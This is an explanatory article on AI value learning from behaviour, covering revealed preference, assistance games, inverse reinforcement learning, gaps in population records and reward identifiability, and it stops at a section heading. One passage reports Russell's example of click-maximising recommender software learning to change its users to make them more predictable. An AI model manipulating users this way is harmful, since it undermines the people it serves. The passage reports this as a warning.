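# Learning human values from incomplete records of behaviour: what AI systems can and cannot know about whole societies

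## What it means to learn a society's values from behaviour

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of having its designers write the values in by hand. It is one approach to AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more humans. Most of the evidence is behaviour, including what people buy, click on, say and write. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research in the field has tended to deal with a single human operator. Moving from one operator to a society adds two difficulties: the members want different things, and most of what they do reaches a machine as a record, if at all.

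### Behaviour, preference, value and interest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has an example that helps distinguish these four. Erna is a guest at an acquaintance's house. For dessert she can have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and she takes nothing because she is polite. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple.

Erna leaves the last apple. That is her behaviour, and a camera could record it. A preference is someone's ranking of one option over another, so which preference Erna has here depends on how we describe the options. She prefers eating an apple to eating nothing, but she also prefers leaving the last one for somebody else to taking it herself. She has both preferences at once, and only the second shows in her behaviour.

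Her value is the thing she goes by when she chooses, in this case consideration for others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". So politeness counts if Erna cares about it for its own sake, and drops out if she is only angling for a second invitation. Her interest, finally, is what would be good for her, whether or not she wants it. If she has hardly eaten all day, her interest may well lie with the apple. (Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person. Some point to material conditions, some to satisfied wishes, some to states of mind such as happiness.)

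### Why preferences stand in for values

Economists came to explain choices by preferences largely because preferences looked measurable. They had earlier explained choices by the quantity of pleasure each option would bring. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should use only rankings. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, an idea known as revealed preference. In its simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for someone if that person ever picks X from options that include Y.

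The method requires that someone who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and rejects X from another set containing both. Erna violates this condition because she takes the apple rather than nothing when the orange is also available, but takes nothing when the orange is removed. She is hardly unusual. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

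Economists have mostly not adopted Samuelson's radical proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he may have changed his mind about it. But machine learning researchers took up the working method. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a "preferentist" approach, in which human choices reveal preferences, a single number for each outcome represents those preferences, and a well-aligned machine makes that number large.

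*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, scoring each against a list of questions. Of these papers, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, while 90% treat values as measurable. In 82%, preferences take the place of values, while 9% start from principles. Most (91%) don't name a particular group of humans whose values the machine should follow. One of the exceptions is a 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which describes aligning the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

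The exact percentages are uncertain. Two annotators scored each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). They agreed more often on the question of preferences or principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. Smart and colleagues also gathered only papers that cite four influential ones, all close to the practice of training AI systems on human preferences, so the 82% probably describes that branch of the field better than the whole. Still, the true share could be well below 79% and remain a majority.

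There are good reasons to use preferences as a stand-in for values. A ranking is compact and a computer can optimise it, while the alternatives tend to be described in words too vague to compute with. But people choose out of concern for others, loyalty to a tradition or a sense of justice, as well as for their own good. A notion of preference wide enough to explain all their choices therefore cannot also measure their welfare, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes and Erna illustrates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a preference records that someone ranked A above B but not why, and the reason is needed to predict their view of a new option C.

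### Russell's proposal

The best-known argument for learning preferences from behaviour comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell thinks this model is unworkable outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. His example is software designed to select social media content that maximises clicks. According to Russell, such software learns to change its users so that their clicking becomes more predictable.

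His replacement, which he also sets out in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell formalises this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one payoff that only the person knows. The robot starts with a range of guesses about the payoff, revises them as it watches what the person does, and acts on them while it continues to watch. The person knows the robot is watching and may choose actions that teach it something. Much of the interest in the proposal comes from the result that, under the game's assumptions, a robot that is unsure what the person wants has no reason to resist being switched off, because the person's reaching for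 the switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad.

Many things can count as behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a robot can learn from a push on its arm, or from a row of shoes by the front door, since somebody must have made the effort to line them up.

Russell lists several unsolved problems, including how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person and what it should do about preferences that change. Applying the third principle to a whole society raises another problem. In the basic game, the robot observes the person directly. Robots can't directly observe everyone in a country, so a system learning a society's values has to rely on records such as purchases, posts, location traces, ratings and archives. The argument for learning from behaviour does not automatically apply to learning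 from recorded behaviour.

### Three routes from evidence to values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each situation or outcome by how much someone wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply this function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Jeon and colleagues use the example of someone who walks around a rug to reach a goal across a room. The system compares that path with the others the person could have taken and discards every reward function under which another path would have been better, such as those that make walking on the rug good or reaching the goal bad. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people choose, because without one the same behaviour is compatible with very different wants. It also needs the choice set, meaning the options the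 person really had. The system has to guess this set, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong reward function.

The second route is to train on preference data. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater, often a person and sometimes another language model, picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers fit a reward function to many thousands of these picks, then train the language model to write answers that score highly on it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the picks without a separate reward function. Preference data show which options the rater had, so researchers don't have to guess them. But there are only two options, and the data don't record what the rater would have preferred to both.

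Text is the third route, and it doesn't require anyone to choose between options. A language model learns to predict how a passage continues, and in doing so it seems to pick up how people use words such as "honest" or "cruel". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, but doubt that they would be good models of humans on their own. Unlike bare choices, text can include people's reasons. But a system could learn exactly what people mean by "cruel" without learning how many of them object to a given practice. Designers can also state values directly as text. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises this approach for leaving open what a value is. Today's language models usually learn from text first and then from preference data.

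### The softmax choice model

The first two routes usually share one formula. Nobody picks the best option every time, so researchers suppose that people pick better options more often:

$$P(\text{choice}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value})$$

Dividing this by the sum of the same expression over every option in the choice set gives a probability. β represents how reliably the person chooses the better option. Economists and psychologists also use this formula, which is often called Boltzmann rationality in AI papers.

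Take a dinner guest for whom an apple is worth 2 and no dessert is worth 1, with β = 1. Then

$$P(\text{apple}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72} \approx 0.73$$

So the guest takes the apple about 73% of the time. This falls to 50% with β = 0 and rises to 95% with β = 3.

Value learning uses the formula backwards, to infer values from choices. Suppose a system starts with even odds on whether an apple is worth one point more to Erna than nothing, or one point less. With β = 1, each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of "less" by e, or about 2.7. After three dinners at which she leaves the last apple, the system is 95% confident that she likes apples less than nothing. This is wrong, and more dinners of the same kind will only make the system more confident. The arithmetic is correct, but the choice set was described as containing an "apple" when it should have said "last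 apple". The softmax model also keeps the odds between apple and nothing the same whatever else is in the basket, whereas Erna's choice between them depends on whether there is also an orange.

Critics worry more broadly that people make systematic mistakes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, people dread losses, are swayed by wording and misjudge small probabilities. A formula that allows only for random mistakes will count these habits as preferences.

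Only the product of β and the difference in value affects the choice. A guest who takes the apple 73% of the time may care about it mildly and choose carefully (a gap of 1, β = 1), or care twice as much and choose less carefully (a gap of 2, β = 0.5). For a single person this ambiguity is just a matter of units, but it matters once several people are involved.

### From one person to a population

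People use "population preference" to mean either how wants are distributed across everyone in a society or a summary of that distribution, such as an average or a majority. These are quite different things to learn.

Suppose a clinic can open in the mornings or in the evenings, in a town of 100 households. Sixty households rate mornings at 6 and evenings at 5. The other forty work day shifts and rate mornings at 0 and evenings at 10. A description of this distribution can be true or false. A majority prefers mornings, 60 to 40, but the average rating is higher for evenings, 7.0 against 3.6. No further fact about the households settles which summary to use, because the choice is a decision about how much a strong preference should count against a larger number of mild ones. Using the average also requires that a 10 mean the same thing in every household. The softmax model cannot establish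 this, because it cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing.

*Data for IRL*, a research summary posted on an online forum, suggests learning a separate reward function for each person and then acting in a way that takes all of them into account. This separates learning what each person values from deciding how to combine those values. Common practice does both at once. Smart and colleagues remark that methods for fine-tuning language models generally treat people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed. A single reward function fitted to everyone's choices already combines their values, whether or not anyone intended it to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, instead of searching for the right way to combine values, people should negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, and the system should follow those standards. Someone would still need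 to know what people left out of the negotiations want.

### Three kinds of gap

A record of a society can be incomplete in three ways. The first is that it leaves people out. *Data for IRL* contrasts a programmer in Silicon Valley with a farmer in India, whose values differ a good deal. People are unrecorded if they are absent from a given dataset, whether or not they are online or known to the state. A farmer who uses a smartphone all day is still unrecorded in a collection of chatbot ratings from California.

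The second kind of gap occurs when the data include a person but only some of what they do. Social media posts are easy to collect, for example, but someone who argues on Facebook may weigh things quite differently at the dinner table, where what they say isn't recorded.

The third problem is missing context. The record includes what people did but not the circumstances that explain it. Suppose a woman in a hurry walks the longer route because she doesn't know about the shortcut. A system that assumes she knew both routes may infer that something along the longer one attracts her.

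These gaps can occur together, and closing one does not close the others. Even if every dinner guest in a country were filmed, a system would still record Erna as disliking apples if the film didn't show the rest of the basket.

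## Which people and which parts of life leave no usable record

### Who is offline

About 2 billion people do not use the internet, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. They write no posts and leave no search history, so a system that learns values from online behaviour learns nothing from them directly. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online, up from 6.1 billion in 2025.

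IT-Online, a South African technology news site, gives ITU's breakdown of internet use. The offline column is simply the remainder.

| Group | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 79% | 21% |
| Women | 74% | 26% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% | 14% |
| Everyone else | 74% | 26% |
| Urban residents | 82% | 18% |
| Rural residents | 63% | 37% |
| High-income countries | 93% | 7% |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 68% |

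The differences look larger when we compare how many people are offline. Women are about a quarter more likely than men to be offline, and rural people are twice as likely as urban people. In low-income countries, about one person in three is online, and people there are almost ten times as likely to be offline as people in high-income countries. So a global dataset with equal numbers of men and women could still consist mostly of people from rich countries.

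This will take a long time to change. In the least developed countries, a UN category of poor and economically vulnerable states, 34% of people were online in 2025 according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), and growth was 7.4% a year. Even if the share of people online grew that fast every year, these countries would need about eleven years to reach today's world average.

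### Why two organisations publish such different numbers

GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, reported in September 2026 that 3.1 billion people live in areas with mobile broadband coverage but do not use mobile internet. Another 270 million live in areas without coverage, according to Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*, a Greek news article on the same findings. The total is roughly 3.4 billion people, compared with ITU's figure of 2 billion.

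Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. ITU counts a person as an internet user if they have been online in the last three months, from any place and on any device. GSMA's headline count, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), includes only people who connect through a 3G or faster network on a device that they own or mainly use themselves. A student who goes online only at a library computer, or a girl who goes online only on her brother's phone, is therefore an internet user in ITU's count but part of the gap in GSMA's.

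Newsbeast reports GSMA's estimate that 650 million people, 8% of the world's population, use mobile internet only on shared or borrowed devices. GSMA's headline shares (59% connected, 38% covered but not using mobile internet, 3% not covered) add up to 100%, so these 650 million must be among those it counts as not using mobile internet.

People who borrow a device account for about half of the disagreement between the GSMA and ITU figures. GSMA counts 4.8 billion people with their own device at the end of 2025, and adding the borrowers gives about 5.5 billion. ITU's figure for 2025 is 6.1 billion. The remaining gap of 600 or 700 million presumably comes at least partly from people who go online only through computers and from differences in how the two organisations make their estimates.

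Which number to use depends on what the record is for. ITU's count is closer to the number of people who leave any trace online. GSMA's is closer to the number whose traces a system could attribute to one person, which is necessary for learning that person's reward function. By that measure, about 41% of humanity is missing, but this overstates the problem because GSMA counts the total population, including babies. Newsbeast reports that 70% of the people in the usage gap have no device of their own, compared with only about one in three adults who don't use mobile internet, so many of the people without a device are children.

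Most people in Africa who don't use mobile internet on their own device already have mobile broadband coverage, so building more masts would do little for them. Nairametrics' *GSMA says Africa has 64% mobile internet usage gap* (2026) reports that mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africa's population, while 28% use mobile internet on their own device. In Malawi, 4G covers 87% of people and 12.5% subscribe to mobile internet, according to Biometric Update's *Africa’s digital ID push runs into mobile internet usage gap*.

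*Nigeria accounts for 140 million mobile internet usage gap, GSMA says* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports a survey of Nigerian adults in which 86% of rural respondents had heard of mobile internet, 51% owned a handset that could use it, and 33% were using it. The urban figures were 97%, 79% and 66%. Most of the rural drop-off comes between hearing of mobile internet and owning a suitable handset, but many rural Nigerians who own one still don't go online.

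Handset prices are a large part of the explanation. GSMA estimates that at the end of 2025 the cheapest internet-enabled handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Memory prices have since risen steeply, which GSMA attributes to demand from AI infrastructure and data centres. GSMA's members sell mobile connections and it campaigns for lower taxes on phones, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this barrier. Even so, a price of three quarters of a month's income would put most people off.

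### What a thin connection leaves behind

IT-Online reports that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind, compared with over 95% in high-income countries. Some of these owners never go online, so their phones produce records of calls and payments but no posts or searches. Even people who do go online may leave little record.

The average mobile data subscription uses 3.4 GB a month in a low-income country and 20 GB in a high-income country, about six times as much. The gap per inhabitant is probably larger, because only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. If every internet user had exactly one subscription, monthly data use would be about 1.1 GB per inhabitant in low-income countries and 18.6 GB in high-income countries, or seventeen times as much.

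Gigabytes are a crude measure of evidence. An hour of video can use more data than a lifetime of text messages, but the messages may reveal far more about what someone cares about. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. In the countries GSMA surveyed, 83% of mobile internet users go online daily, yet Newsbeast reports that many of them do only one or two things there, and that women and rural residents do fewer things than men and city dwellers. Someone who uses the internet only to call relatives abroad might count as covered in a dataset because she has an account, but the dataset would contain almost nothing about her.

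Shared phones cause a different kind of error, because the record exists but belongs to several people. Suppose a father and daughter share a phone and watch either cricket or dramas on it. He prefers cricket by 3 points and she prefers dramas by 3 points. In the softmax model with β = 1, he picks cricket 95% of the time and she picks it 5% of the time. If he makes three quarters of the choices, the phone's history shows cricket

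$$0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.05 \approx 73\%$$

of the time. A system that assumes a single user will infer someone who prefers cricket by about 1 point. Nobody in the house is like that. The father's strong preference has become a mild one and the daughter's has vanished. More data will not help, since a longer history would contain the same mixture. If each made half of the choices, the system would conclude that the user didn't care either way.

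A system could sometimes separate the people who share a phone, for example if a daughter only ever had it after school. But people who share a phone may also hide things from each other. Sambasivan and colleagues (2018), in a study of women's phone privacy in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, found that women deleted messages and browsing history, locked particular apps, or avoided some uses of the phone altogether because relatives might see. The choices they most wanted to keep private are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record, and separating users cannot recover a search that a woman decided not to make.

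People with good internet access can also be missing from particular datasets, for instance because they don't use chatbots or because little training text exists in their language.

### Births and deaths outside the registers

People who are offline may still appear in official records. A birth register helps establish how many people exist and where, which anyone correcting a lopsided dataset needs to know, but it doesn't show what those people value.

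UNICEF estimated in December 2024 that 77% of the world's children under five had their births registered, leaving around 150 million unregistered. In Sub-Saharan Africa the share registered was 51%. More than 50 million other children were registered but had no birth certificate. The certificate matters because many countries require identity papers to register a SIM card or open a bank account. People without them may later be missing from phone and bank records too, or appear in them under a relative's name.

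Death records are even less complete than birth records. The World Health Organization estimated in 2021 that four in ten deaths worldwide go unregistered, and that in its African region only one in ten is registered. Unregistered births make a population look too small, while unregistered deaths make it look too large because the dead remain in the records. These errors can cancel out in the total but still distort the age distribution, because the missing people are babies and the extra people are mostly old.

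UNICEF relies heavily on household surveys to estimate how many births go unregistered. Interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask whether each young child has been registered. The estimate can therefore be no more accurate than the surveys.

### People whom censuses and surveys omit

Household surveys begin with a list of households, but some people don't live in one. In *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (2013), Roy Carr-Hill pointed out that surveys in developing countries typically exclude, by design, homeless people, people in institutions and nomadic or pastoralist people. In practice they also tend to miss people in slums, insecure areas and households that keep breaking up and re-forming. He estimated that about 250 million people worldwide were missing from the lists that surveys use.

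This figure is necessarily rough, because no list of these people exists. They made up about 3.5% of the world's population at the time, and are few compared with the 2 billion people who are offline. But Carr-Hill argued that most of them are very poor. If they all belonged to the poorest fifth of humanity, they would make up about a sixth of it. Including them would barely change an average over everybody, but it could considerably change a conclusion about what the poorest people want.

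Many censuses try to count everyone who lives in a country, whatever their legal status, but undocumented migrants who fear deportation have reason not to answer the door to an official. A survey that draws its sample from a population register can't select anyone who isn't on it.

A census can also miscount particular groups while getting the total right, even in a rich country that spends heavily on it. After the 2020 census in the United States, the Census Bureau interviewed a separate sample of households and checked whether the census had counted the people in them. It found a net error of 0.24% in the national total, too small to distinguish from zero. But the census had undercounted Hispanic people by about 5%, Black people by about 3.3% and American Indians living on reservations by about 5.6%, and had overcounted non-Hispanic white people by about 1.6%. The check left out people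 in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.

Elsewhere, the census may be old. India, which has the largest usage gap of any country at 710 million people, held its last census in 2011, postponed the one due in 2021, and has scheduled the next for early 2027. Survey designers normally use the most recent census to choose which areas to visit, so a settlement that has grown up since then may have little or no chance of being selected.

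### The Demographic and Health Surveys

For many poor countries, the best information about people who leave no digital record has come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). The US Agency for International Development started the programme in 1984, which has since supported more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries. Interviewers go from house to house with a questionnaire, so respondents don't need a phone or the ability to read.

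The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are best known as a source on child mortality, contraception and disease, but they are relevant to value learning because interviewers also ask people what they want. They ask a woman with children to imagine going back to the time before she had any, and to say how many she would choose to have in her whole life. They also ask whether she wanted her recent pregnancies when they happened. The answers are imperfect, partly because few mothers like to tell a stranger that they wanted fewer children than they have, but they come from millions of women whose wishes appear in no other dataset.

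In February 2025 the US government terminated the programme's funding while it was dismantling the agency. Work stopped, including on surveys already under way. Later that year the Gates Foundation provided $25 million in bridge funding, which let some of the work resume but did not replace the long-term funder. UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys cover many of the same topics.

The loss does not show up at once, because statisticians can project old surveys forward. The projections get worse with time, and without a new survey it's hard to tell by how much. Estimates of unregistered births also become less reliable, since the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) have been one of their main sources.

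### Care, subsistence, cash, worship and talk

Even if every adult had a phone and a birth certificate, most of what people do would still leave no record that a value-learning system could use.

*The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimated an average day for all of humanity, children included, by combining labour statistics with time-use surveys, in which people typically report what they did over a day in short intervals. On average, people spend 9.1 hours asleep or in bed and about 2.6 of the remaining 14.9 hours on economic activity. Even a complete record of everybody's work would therefore omit more than four fifths of waking life.

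The missing share isn't necessarily four fifths, because some leisure leaves detailed records, such as every film watched on a streaming service, and much work leaves none. No survey directly measures how much of a day gets recorded, and the amount must vary enormously between a programmer and a herder.

Unpaid care is the biggest gap in the record for which there are good numbers. In *Care Work and Care Jobs for the Future of Decent Work* (2018), the International Labour Organization used time-use surveys from 64 countries to estimate that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, the equivalent of 2 billion people working eight-hour days. This includes cooking, cleaning, and looking after children and sick relatives. Women do about three quarters of it, averaging 4 hours 25 minutes a day against 1 hour 23 minutes for men. A dataset of purchases or paid work could therefore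 include equal numbers of men and women and still miss more of what women do.

Gaps in the record can also lead a system to misinterpret the behaviour that was recorded. Suppose a woman closes her market stall every Thursday afternoon to sit with her mother. If she accepts mobile payments, her records show no income for those hours. A system with only the payment data might infer that she values free time over income, when she is giving up both to be with her mother.

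Subsistence work leaves little record. A farmer who eats her own maize makes no sale, and if she also plants some millet in case the rains fail, using seed she kept from last year, she makes no purchase. Her decision to plant the millet would be good evidence of how she weighs a bigger harvest against a safer one. Cash sales often leave no receipt. The ILO has estimated that there are about 2 billion informal workers, roughly 60% of everyone in work, and many of them deal mostly in cash. When two people haggle over a price, each learns something about how much the other wants the deal, but usually neither writes it down.

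Religious values are also hard to infer from records, because much religious practice consists of not doing things. Someone who fasts, keeps the Sabbath or refuses to pay interest on principle may be acting on their most important values. Transaction records list what people bought, so a meal that someone chose not to eat looks the same as one they forgot or couldn't afford.

Most conversation also leaves no usable record. Mehl and colleagues (2007) fitted 396 university students in the United States and Mexico with recorders that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and estimated from the samples that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. Students may well talk more than other people, but even at half that rate a person would speak nearly 3 million words a year, far more than most people write. Time-use surveys are not much help, since people talk while they cook, travel and work,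 and a diary that asks for one main activity will list the cooking. Yet people often explain in conversation why they did something, including things that a dataset does record.

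## Inferring values when the context of an act is missing

A system without access to people's own explanations has to infer their reasons from what they did. The same act can fit several reasons even if every moment of a person's life is on record, and missing context makes the right one harder to infer.

### Why complete data would still be ambiguous

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) ask how much unlimited data on someone's behaviour could reveal about their reward function. They assume that the system knows how the person chooses and how the world responds to each action. Even then, several reward functions would usually produce exactly the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish between them. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward function partially identifiable,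 because the data can only narrow it down to a group.

To find out which reward functions belong to the same group, Skalse and colleagues look for changes to a reward function that leave behaviour as it was. For a person who follows the softmax model, they prove that there are only two kinds. One moves reward from one step of a journey to another:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

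Here s is where the person is, a is what they do, s′ is where they end up, and γ is the weight they give to the next step compared with this one. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each place.

Suppose a woman walks from home to a well and then on to her field, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 at the well and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the well gives her an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Leaving it takes away 5, which counts as 4.5 when she looks ahead from home. The two cancel, so she walks as before. A system watching her cannot tell whether she enjoys reaching the well and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about either.

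The other kind of change involves luck. Suppose half of a fisherman's trips end with a catch. If a catch is worth 10 to him and an empty net −2, a trip is worth 4 on average. A trip is also worth 4 to a man who likes being on the water and rates both outcomes at 4, so the two men go out equally often.

This ambiguity is often harmless. A machine that only has to decide whether to lend these men a boat can treat them alike and be right about both. But suppose a dam upstream cuts the chance of a catch to 10%. A trip is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 to the first man and still 4 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where an action has different consequences in a new environment, the old behaviour puts essentially no limit on the reward a system might wrongly assign to it. The proof requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, which seems true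 of most things people want.

Evidence from a second environment can help. If the fisherman also uses a lake where one trip in five brings a catch, and his choices there imply that a trip is worth 0.4, then only the values 10 and −2 fit both lakes. But this inference requires knowing the odds at each lake, which a record of boats leaving the shore doesn't include.

More surprisingly, people's mistakes can be informative. A rater who always picks the better of two answers reveals only their order, but if the rater makes more mistakes when the answers are close in value, the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart they are. This works only if the rater's mistakes follow the softmax model exactly, so it would be unwise to rely on it with real people.

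### Separating wants from mistakes

The previous results assume that the system knows how a person's wants lead to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Different pairs of p and R can produce the same behaviour, so the observer can't recover R from behaviour alone, just as someone told only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't work out the first number.

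A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can define a planner that ignores what the person wants and always produces that behaviour. So without assumptions about how rational people are, a system cannot rule out any reward function, however much behaviour it observes.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. An explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour itself. They show that some absurd explanations are almost that short. Erna, who left the last apple, might want nothing and act as she does anyway. She might want exactly what she does at each moment. Or she might want the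 opposite of everything she does and always pick the worst option. Each explanation adds only a few lines of code to a description of her behaviour.

We can't even use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour from one that reverses everything they want. If the planner, the part of the model that turns wants into actions, reverses those wants back, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

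Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They reason that a sensible explanation must say how large each bias is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation must also settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. A critic could reject this reasoning, or object that program length depends on the programming language. The first objection doesn't rule out the mirror image, and the second does so only for languages in which reversing a sign takes a lot of code.

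Normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, would help. These are beliefs about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable that don't come from observing behaviour. Even fairly weak ones exclude some possibilities. "People want something" rules out the first absurd version of Erna, "people make mistakes" the second, and "people get what they want more often than chance would allow" the third. But a great many reward functions remain possible.

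Stronger assumptions about particular biases narrow the range further. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a standard model, which allows only for random mistakes, gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it, the model treats the whole episode as random, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A second model allows that Alice may give extra weight to immediate effort, a common account of procrastination. It never gives a high probability that she doesn't care. Steinhardt and Evans knew which bias to include because they had invented Alice, but for real people there are many candidate biases.

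Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to model human behaviour more accurately. One group tested many models of human bias and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Another group tried to learn the planner from data and met serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of behaviour will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

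Designers therefore have to supply the assumptions, which matter most when people leave few records to check them against. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If designers base their model of mistakes on American intuitions, it might treat an Indian villager's reasons as mistakes.

### Options that the record doesn't show

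A villager visits a clinic on 10% of the occasions when she is ill. If staying at home is worth 0 and she follows the softmax model with β = 1, then

$$\text{value} - \text{cost} = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.2$$

Her visits reveal only this difference. A system with the clinic's attendance register and no map might assume that getting there costs her nothing. It would infer that care is worth −2.2 to her, so that she would rather not be treated. But if the fare, the walk and the lost day's work together cost her 4, care is worth +1.8. She would then use a clinic next door

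$$\frac{e^{1.8}}{1+e^{1.8}} \approx 86\%$$

of the time. The answer depends entirely on the cost that the system assumes.

| Assumed cost of the journey | Inferred value of care | Predicted use of a clinic next door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 1 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 3 | +0.8 | 69% |
| 4 | +1.8 | 86% |

Every row fits the register perfectly, and a longer register would not help to choose between them. As with the fisherman, the rows lead to the same predictions as long as nothing changes, but the top row would give a health ministry reason to close the clinic for lack of demand, while the bottom row would give it reason to build more.

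A change in the cost would help. Suppose a new bus halves the cost of the journey and her visits rise from 10% to 45%. The difference between value and cost has gone from −2.2 to −0.2, so half the cost is 2 and the full cost is 4. Comparing villages at different distances could also work, provided that people in each want care equally. That might be false if people who worry about their health move closer to town.

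In the clinic example, the system is wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error in general, and gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper packet that contained more. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

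Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot watched a person cross a grid containing lava and then inferred what the person wanted. The robot had a list of routes the person could have taken, and the researchers made this list wrong in various ways. Perhaps surprisingly, in every category of error, at least half of the cases caused no loss compared with having the right list.

The worst losses came when the best route was on the robot's list but not open to the person, and the person also had routes missing from the robot's list. Some of these losses were about ten times the largest in the most similar categories. In the extreme case, the person's best option looks like the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot learns the opposite of the truth. The worlds were small and artificial, with 24 cases per category, so the proportions may not carry over to real records. But the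 clinic example has the same structure. The system's list includes a visit with no journey, which the villager cannot choose, and omits the visit with a long journey, which she can.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect some errors, because it sees the person do something it had assumed was impossible. It could then act cautiously. The clinic's register would never reveal such an error, because staying at home is on everybody's list of options.

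### Beliefs that the record doesn't show

People act on what they believe, but few records include their beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew the opening hours will look for another motive, such as a fondness for walking. They also consider a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, he may have picked up the wrong bottle, or he may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences.

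The villager might stay at home because she thinks the clinic has run out of medicine. Suppose she puts the chance of finding medicine at one in five, treatment is worth 9 to her and a wasted visit is worth nothing. A visit is then worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and she will behave exactly like someone who is sure of being treated and values it at 1.8. A system that assumes she is sure of treatment would underestimate its value to her by a factor of five, even if it knew the burden of the journey. If she is wrong about the medicine, telling her what is in stock could do more good than a new clinic.

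Forgetting causes similar errors. A person who keeps forgetting their password and resetting it may look, from their keystrokes, like someone who intends to reset passwords. These errors are easy to spot in a single case when we know the context, but much harder to find in a million rows of data that lack it.

### Plans seen in pieces

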